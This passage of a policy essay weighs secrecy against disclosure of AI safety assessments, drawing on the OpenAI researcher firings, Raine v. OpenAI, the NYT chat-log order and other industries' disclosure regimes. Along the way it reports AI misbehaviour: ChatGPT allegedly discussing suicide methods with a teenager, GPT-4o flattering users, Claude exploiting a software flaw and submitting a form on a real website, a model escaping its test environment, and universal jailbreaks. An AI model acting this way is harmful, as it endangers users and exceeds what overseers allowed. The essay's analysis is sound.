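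OpenAI could be right that the researchers broke its policies even if, as they say, they leaked nothing, because an employee can break a rule about where to discuss company business without revealing a secret. OpenAI has a fair interest in enforcing such rules, especially as it gives more evaluators access. But if the rules for working with METR were still changing, as Korbak and colleagues say, dismissal looks harsh for a first misjudgement. OpenAI disputes that it was a first misjudgement but hasn't published its evidence.

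No American whistleblower law seems to protect an employee who gives confidential information to a private evaluator. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no such law and thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he withheld judgement on the firings. SB 53's list of recipients supports his reading of current law. Grassley's bill would not change this, since it protects reports to federal officials, Congress and people inside the company.

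His view is reasonable because a regulator has a legal duty to protect what it receives, while anyone can set up a safety organisation, so a law would need criteria for which ones count. Illinois, for instance, could let employees speak freely to the auditors its law will require from 2028. METR is also an unusual case because OpenAI had invited it in. Korbak's defence is that the company had authorised his conversations, which is more a question about his instructions and contract than about whistleblowing.

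The researchers might have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them for warnings they gave inside the company. All three arguably qualify as covered employees, and SB 53 protects reports to a superior. They would still have to show that their warnings concerned a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and that the warnings contributed to their dismissals. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests, but the published accounts don't identify a particular warning that led to the dismissals.

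The letter warns that the firings have made other staff afraid to speak. In a memo shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader at OpenAI replied that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. One recommendation was that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but according to Mowshowitz, the company announced new assessments with METR in November.

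On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three people it fired had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. Citing The New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar. If the account is accurate, employees revealed a problem that outsiders would have struggled to discover by testing the model, but the public heard about it only after the attack.

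### How a lawsuit opens a company's files

If one of the researchers sued, OpenAI would probably have to explain the dismissal in much more detail. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it asks for, a process called discovery. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial. A company can't refuse to hand over a document just because it is embarrassing or contains a trade secret. Unlike voluntary audits, discovery covers emails and chat messages in which staff argued about a test result before anyone wrote the official version.

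Documents handed to the other side in a lawsuit can stay private. The judge usually issues a protective order, which limits who may read confidential material and forbids them to use it outside the case. The most sensitive documents may go only to the lawyers and their experts, so even the person who sued can't read them. If a lawyer files a document with the court, the public can normally see it, but either side can ask the judge to seal it, meaning to keep it out of the public file. California judges are supposed to seal a record only when another interest outweighs the public's right to see it, and to seal no more than necessary. Documents that nobody files stay private without a sealing order.

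A lawsuit against Meta made public an internal argument about chatbot safety that no system card would have included. New Mexico's attorney general had sued the company over harm to children, and in January 2026 the court file revealed internal messages about Meta's chatbot companions. According to the state's filing, safety staff had objected to romantic companions that minors could use, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had resisted tighter limits. Meta accused the state of selecting documents misleadingly and said that Zuckerberg had not wanted explicit chatbots available to younger users. The messages establish that staff raised the objection, but not whether the state or Meta is right about Zuckerberg's decision.

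### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court that August. Much of what the public first learned about the case therefore came from Adam's own chat records rather than from legal discovery.

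The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with Adam, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a farewell note. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If so, the detector worked, but the company had not connected it to an adequate response. Parents would learn very little about that response from a published score for the detector's accuracy, even a good one.

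One of the Raines' two main claims about safety testing is that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's May 2024 launch to beat a Google announcement, squeezing months of planned testing into a week. They say Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Part of this draws on 2024 newspaper reports in which people at OpenAI described a rushed process. The company said then that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners.

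The second claim in the complaint is that GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but scored 73.5 per cent in later tests with conversations of several turns. The tests were different, so the two scores don't precisely measure the effect of conversation length. But the general point is the best established in the dispute about testing, because OpenAI conceded it outside court on the day the Raines sued, writing that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

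In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm. They compared public versions of the company's instructions to its models. An older version required ChatGPT to refuse such conversations, while one from May 2024 required it to stay in them and offer support. The change in wording is public, but its purpose is disputed. Some clinicians would see an abrupt refusal as dangerous for a suicidal teenager, so the newer rule could have been a sincere attempt to help. Internal emails about the change would be far better evidence of OpenAI's reasons than the rules themselves, and the parents could get them through discovery.

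OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had shown signs of risk for years, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by getting round its safeguards. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, citing the sensitivity of the material. Sealing them protects Adam's privacy, but it leaves the public with only the extracts each side chose. The same conversations could contain both the 100 referrals and the hundreds of flagged messages. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether the Raines' allegations were true or whether ChatGPT had caused the death.

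Discovery also lets companies request private information from the people who sue them. OpenAI's lawyers asked Adam's family for a list of people who attended his memorial, and for videos and eulogies. A company's lawyers can argue that they need to find witnesses who knew about other causes of distress, but a grieving parent could easily decide that a lawsuit isn't worth such requests.

The case may already have influenced the product. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the lawsuit and released them a month later, though it was already working on protections for younger users. The Raines want other measures too, including an independent monitor to check every quarter whether OpenAI is complying with a court order. If they win, the court could impose an audit that SB 53 doesn't require.

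### The order for 20 million conversations

Discovery can affect the privacy of people who have no part in a dispute, as a copyright case shows. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but until the order lapsed that September, users who deleted a chat could not rely on it being erased. Some users asked to join the case so they could object, and the judge refused.

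The newspapers in the case then asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. It later asked to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the case. On that estimate, the newspapers' lawyers could receive 20 million conversations, possibly each from a different user, to get fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

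Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers the whole sample in November 2025, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order in January 2026. The judges thought that removing identifying details and restricting access under the protective order protected users enough. They also accepted that chats without copied articles could matter, because such chats help show how people use ChatGPT and so whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed the newspapers' copyright.

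Anyone suing over safety could similarly argue for access to other users' conversations. To estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to suicidal users, an expert needs both the conversations that went well and those that went badly, and these come from people with no part in the case. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned suicide, the sample would contain about 2,000 such conversations, enough for a useful estimate. But the newspapers' experts can't do that study because the protective order limits them to the copyright claims. Removing names wouldn't fully protect the people in those chats, since someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may be easy to recognise. A court could reduce this risk by having a neutral expert count the bad replies on OpenAI's premises and give both sides only the totals.

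### When a case settles

Most American civil cases end without a trial, and a settlement can keep documents from becoming public. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury examined how Character.AI had tested its chatbots or what its staff knew.

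Families have good reasons to settle. A trial could take years, they might lose, and they would have to hear strangers argue about their child in public. Lawyers in later cases can request the same documents, but they need a new client who has been harmed, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

Some states limit this kind of secrecy. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act bars courts from concealing a "public hazard" and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. People affected by the hazard, including journalists, can challenge the secrecy. SB 53 gives readers no similar way to challenge a redaction. The Florida act's drafters had physical products in mind, and whether a judge would apply it to a chatbot or to a settlement in federal court is uncertain.

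## Which reasons for keeping assessments secret are good ones?

Companies have several serious reasons for withholding parts of a safety assessment, each valid for some kinds of information. But a company can easily withhold a whole document for a reason that justifies removing only one paragraph. A restriction is easier to defend if it is the narrowest that would prevent the harm, such as delaying publication, releasing only a summary, limiting access to vetted readers, or sealing a copy that a court or regulator can open later. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential, but think legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining all the gaps in published accounts of outside assessments.

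### What rivals could learn

Developing a leading model involves many expensive failures, which a competitor could skip if it learned which methods had worked. An assessment can reveal those methods. For example, a full explanation of why a model became better at hacking might describe the training data and rewards responsible. If faster AI progress is dangerous, keeping these details secret may also protect the public, which is the best argument for Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report.

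The argument that disclosure helps competitors applies to training methods, unreleased products and some testing techniques. It is weaker for most safety results, which describe what a model does and reveal little about how the company built it. A rival can buy access to a released chatbot and measure how often it gives bad advice about self-harm, so publishing the rate tells the rival almost nothing new. A company can usually publish a summary of the result without the method and have an outside expert check the full version. Companies negotiating a merger already use a similar arrangement called "clean teams", whose members read the other firm's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could exploit them. Secrets also lose value with age, so a company could often publish a testing method a year or two later.

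### The limits of trade-secret law

Trade-secret law mainly protects a company against people who steal or leak its secrets. It doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently, and it doesn't by itself entitle a company to refuse a lawful demand from a court or regulator. But the definition of a trade secret is very broad, and Hattingh notes that it could cover computing power, system prompts and research ideas. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, workforce diversity figures and software that American courts use in sentencing.

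Legislators can limit trade secret protection when health or safety is at stake. California already excludes certain health and safety data from protection, and Pennsylvania can require disclosures about storage tanks even if they reveal trade secrets. Hattingh also cites a proposed federal law that would shield AI developers from some liability if they published safety information, and let them redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. Offering a benefit in exchange for disclosure makes it harder for a company to argue, as Monsanto did, that the government has taken its property.

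American workplace rules on hazardous chemicals let a manufacturer keep an ingredient's exact identity secret, but the manufacturer must still tell workers how the ingredient can hurt them and how to protect themselves. In a medical emergency, it must immediately tell the treating doctor or nurse what the ingredient is, and can ask for a confidentiality agreement afterwards. A similar rule for chatbots would let a company keep its training methods secret but require it to disclose any harm it had found.

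The line would sometimes be harder to draw for chatbots, because the training method can cause the harm. OpenAI could hardly have explained why GPT-4o flattered people without mentioning its new reward for thumbs-up ratings. The company disclosed the reward voluntarily and doesn't seem to have suffered commercially for it.

### What attackers could use

A prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to help with a weapon is dangerous, and nobody can take it back once it is published. The answers to a good test of a chatbot's biology knowledge can be dangerous too, since they may explain how to fix a failed experiment. Even a score alone could show an attacker which company's model has the weakest safeguards.

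But determined attackers run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, so a company that hides the fact that such weaknesses exist mostly hides it from its customers. Attackers gain much more from instructions for beating a safeguard than from learning that someone has beaten it or how often attempts succeed.

The right restriction depends partly on whether anyone can remove the danger. If a company can repair a faulty filter, it only needs to delay publishing the assessment until it has done so. Knowledge of how to handle a pathogen stays dangerous even after the company has fixed its chatbot, so only vetted specialists should see transcripts that contain it, and that restriction should probably be permanent.

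Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is a good example of a narrow restriction. It describes four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also notified the affected government agencies and briefed the White House. This let the public learn what Claude had done while giving the agencies a chance to repair their websites. Anthropic could publish more once those repairs are finished.

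Security is also a reason to limit what outside evaluators can access inside a company. Hurel and colleagues describe how such limits can leave evaluators without the information they need. Although their report is mostly about the dangers of access, they recommend that security concerns not hinder safety-critical testing.

### Test questions that end up in training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers, so a model can score well by remembering the answers. For example, a model that can solve only half of a test's 100 questions would normally score about 50, but it will score about 65 if 30 of the questions have leaked and it remembers all 30 answers. On a safety test, leaked questions could make a model look more dangerous than it is, or safer if it has learned the approved replies to those particular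 prompts.

There is some evidence that models memorise public test questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a widely used public set. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the most capable models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

This is a good reason to withhold current questions and answers, but not the number of questions, the topics, the grading rules or the score. A company can publish a few sample questions and let a vetted reader inspect the rest. It can also release the questions when it retires a test, as exam boards do with past papers, unless the questions are hazardous.

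Outside evaluators need the same protection from companies. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an evaluator's questions without consent. They also suggest that evaluators include "canary" data in their tests, which is distinctive material that lets them check later whether a model was trained on it.

### The people in the transcripts

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing their names may not hide who they are. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town, her relatives and her dog. A long conversation with a chatbot could easily reveal more than a list of searches.

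Privacy is a strong reason not to publish real conversations, but it doesn't apply to most test transcripts, which contain no real user. Transluce could publish its transcripts because it had invented the people in them. Privacy also doesn't usually prevent a company from publishing totals, such as how many conversations it examined and how many went wrong, as long as each total covers enough people that nobody can pick out an individual.

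The privacy also belongs to the user, so the company shouldn't be the only one to decide who sees the conversations. Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from transcripts that people had chosen to share. For a user who hasn't agreed to share, the narrowest useful restriction is probably to let a few vetted researchers study the conversations on the company's computers and take away only totals. Some users would object even to that, and a company could let them opt out.

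### Would companies test less?

A company that must publish everything might run fewer awkward tests, or describe the results too vaguely to be useful to anyone. It can avoid bad press like OpenAI's over emotional dependence by not testing. Test results can also help an injured person's lawyers show that the company knew about a danger.

Medicine offers some evidence that publication can change behaviour for the worse. Around 1990 New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, first for each hospital and later for each surgeon, and Pennsylvania did something similar. In 2003 the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that these reports had led hospitals and surgeons to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients had done worse as a result. But other researchers credited New York's reports with reducing deaths.

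Staff need to be able to try out a new test without publishing every confused early result, even if other tests are compulsory and their results must be published. If every large developer had to run a common set of tests on self-harm or emotional dependence, none could avoid a bad score by skipping them. A fixed reporting form such as STREAM would also leave less room for vagueness. But companies would train for the compulsory tests, and no fixed set would cover a danger nobody had yet noticed.

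The need for frankness is a good reason to keep drafts, exploratory tests and staff disagreements secret, but a poor reason to hide a finished test because the company did badly. American law gives hospitals a limited protection of this kind. Since 2005 they have been able to send analyses of their mistakes to patient-safety organisations, and lawyers generally can't use those analyses in court, though the patient's medical record stays available. A chatbot company could similarly publish its final result and the facts behind it, while keeping its early discussions in a sealed file that a regulator could open after a serious incident.

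### Sorting six pieces of information

| Information | Good reason to restrict it | Narrowest restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | An exact figure could help rivals work out costs and methods | Publish a range and show the exact figure to an auditor |
| A test score | Rarely any, unless it points attackers to an unrepaired weakness | None, or a short delay |
| A test question | Publication would spoil the test, and a few questions are hazardous | Publish samples and retired questions, with vetted readers for the rest |
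| A harmful transcript | It may contain dangerous instructions or a real person's secrets | Publish a description and an edited extract, with vetted readers for the full text |
| A staff survey | Staff may be less frank if others can identify them | Publish the questions and totals, and seal the individual answers |
| A list of known failures | Attackers could use the ones nobody has fixed | Publish the types and rates now, and the details after repair |

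The staff survey probably has the weakest claim to complete secrecy. METR could judge Anthropic's from the questions and totals, without anyone's name. When Boeing surveyed employees who certified its aircraft on behalf of the American regulator, 39 per cent felt "undue pressure" from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported a safety concern, according to Brundage and colleagues. These figures identify nobody, and they would have been very useful to the public before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

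It is harder to judge whether companies have good reason to keep their use of computing power secret. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material it couldn't publish. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). These included models that had set new performance records.

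In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also includes a graph of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI had published its own the month before, and Kaplan says that companies rarely share such data.

The two statements aren't contradictory. An upper limit for most of a year's models reveals much less than the exact figure for each, and it doesn't explain how Anthropic got so much from so little computing. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had also included a measure of how the company divides its computing power between uses. These disclosures show that "compute information" is too broad a category to keep secret as a whole, and that the company chooses when to release it. Kaplan was arguing about how the industry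 should limit its own pace, and the figures supported his view that training compute alone is a poor guide to what a model can do.

Outsiders especially need this number because California's SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the state counts operations as Kaplan does, that duty may not have applied to most of the Claude models released in 2026, although Anthropic publishes system cards voluntarily. The public can seldom check whether a model passes the threshold. Our World in Data, a research publication, reported in December that about half of the 1,102 notable models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI had no figure for training compute. Many of the models with no figure were the newest leading ones. The highest estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, was about nine times California's threshold.

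### What people exposed to a risk can claim

The case for a public entitlement to see safety assessments rests on the fact that companies profit from imposing risks on other people. Someone who knows about a risk can often reduce it. A parent can supervise a child's use of a chatbot, a clinic can choose another supplier, and a voter can support stricter rules. A company that conceals the risk takes those choices away. Users can at least stop using a product, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a chatbot may never have used one or accepted the risk by agreeing to its terms of service.

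This gives people a claim to know how serious the risk is and what the company has done about it, but not automatically a claim to see every document. People can reasonably ride in a lift without reading its inspection records because someone other than the manufacturer has inspected it and could have put it out of service.

A company shouldn't be the sole judge of its own product, even if its staff are honest, because it loses money when it decides the product isn't ready. Brundage and colleagues use the 737 MAX as a warning. The American regulator had delegated more and more of its work to Boeing, managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns, and 346 people died in two crashes.

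AI companies have accepted some of this. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work", and that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. Anthropic still decides what goes into that accounting, so the promise needs an outside check.

A common argument against publishing the raw material is that most people couldn't use it. Few parents could judge 1,000 transcripts, and many would misread a score such as OpenAI's for emotional dependence as the failure rate in ordinary chats. On this view, a clear summary from an expert would serve the public better.

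People need the summary, but they also benefit when other experts can check it. A 2001 medical journal article on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, described the drug as generally well tolerated and effective. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial using the manufacturer's full study report and patient records. They found the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had increased harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Hardly any parents could have done that analysis, but many had reason to want it done. Giving access to a single vetted reader would not have been enough either, since experts had also written the original article.

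### Accountants, drug regulators and crash investigators

Other industries have had to balance secrecy and safety for much longer. AI companies and evaluators most often draw the comparison with financial audit. An auditor can read contracts, bank records and board minutes that the public never sees. Investors get the company's accounts and the auditor's opinion on whether they are fair. If the company withholds an important record, the auditor may have to qualify that opinion or refuse to give one, so secrecy can count against the company. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similarly unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. They also suggest that the auditor confirm that any published summary of its report is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes about redactions.

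The comparison with financial audits fails mainly because accountants have detailed shared rules and embedded evaluators don't. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation either. An opinion that a model's risk is "low" therefore means less than an opinion that a set of accounts is fair. Shareholders who dislike what an audit reveals can also vote to replace the company's directors, but chatbot users can't.

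Financial auditing has had serious failures too. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the auditor a strong reason to keep Enron happy. The United States then created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted their other business with the companies they audit, but no such board exists for AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A partnership that large would at least raise questions under the rules for financial auditors.

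European drug regulation gives the public much more of the evidence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes clinical study reports, which can run to thousands of pages, for many of the medicines it assesses. Companies propose redactions, and the agency decides which to accept. In the policy's early years, it accepted only about a quarter of those proposed on commercial grounds.

In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release a study report on request. The manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, had argued that a general presumption of confidentiality covered the whole report on its drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The court rejected that argument and held that a company must identify any passage it wants to keep secret and explain specifically how its release would cause harm. This rule is stricter than the American frontier AI laws, which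 leave redactions to the company.

Drug makers can tolerate this openness partly because other laws protect them. They usually have patents, and for years after approval a competitor can't rely on their trial data to get its own version approved. An AI company that published its training methods would have much weaker protection. Unlike a drug, a chatbot may also have changed by the time people read its assessment, and a working jailbreak is usually more useful to criminals than a drug study report.

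The ruling may not apply to the model reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office either. EU courts have accepted general presumptions of confidentiality for some other files, such as those from merger investigations, and the AI Office could argue that its supervision of AI companies is more like such an investigation. But test results on self-harm are much more like clinical trial data than a merger file, and the drug makers' experience suggests that companies can survive having to justify each redaction.

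Air accident investigators normally publish a final report that explains the causes and recommends changes, but they keep some of the evidence confidential. Under international rules, they investigate to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, they may not release cockpit voice recordings, though they can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Lawyers can't use the investigators' report as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it safer for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate. Bereaved families can still sue and gather their own evidence.

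Air crash investigation would be a good model for events like the attack on Hugging Face. Crash investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders, whereas the researchers who investigated that attack had only the access OpenAI allowed. The model works less well for most of the harm that chatbots do to their users. An airliner crash is obvious, but a chatbot can encourage one person's delusions in private for months, and nobody will investigate unless someone notices. Airlines also have a common interest in sharing what they learn, because one airline's crash frightens the others' passengers too. AI companies share that interest to some extent, but explaining how a model broke out of its test environment might also help a competitor build a more capable one.
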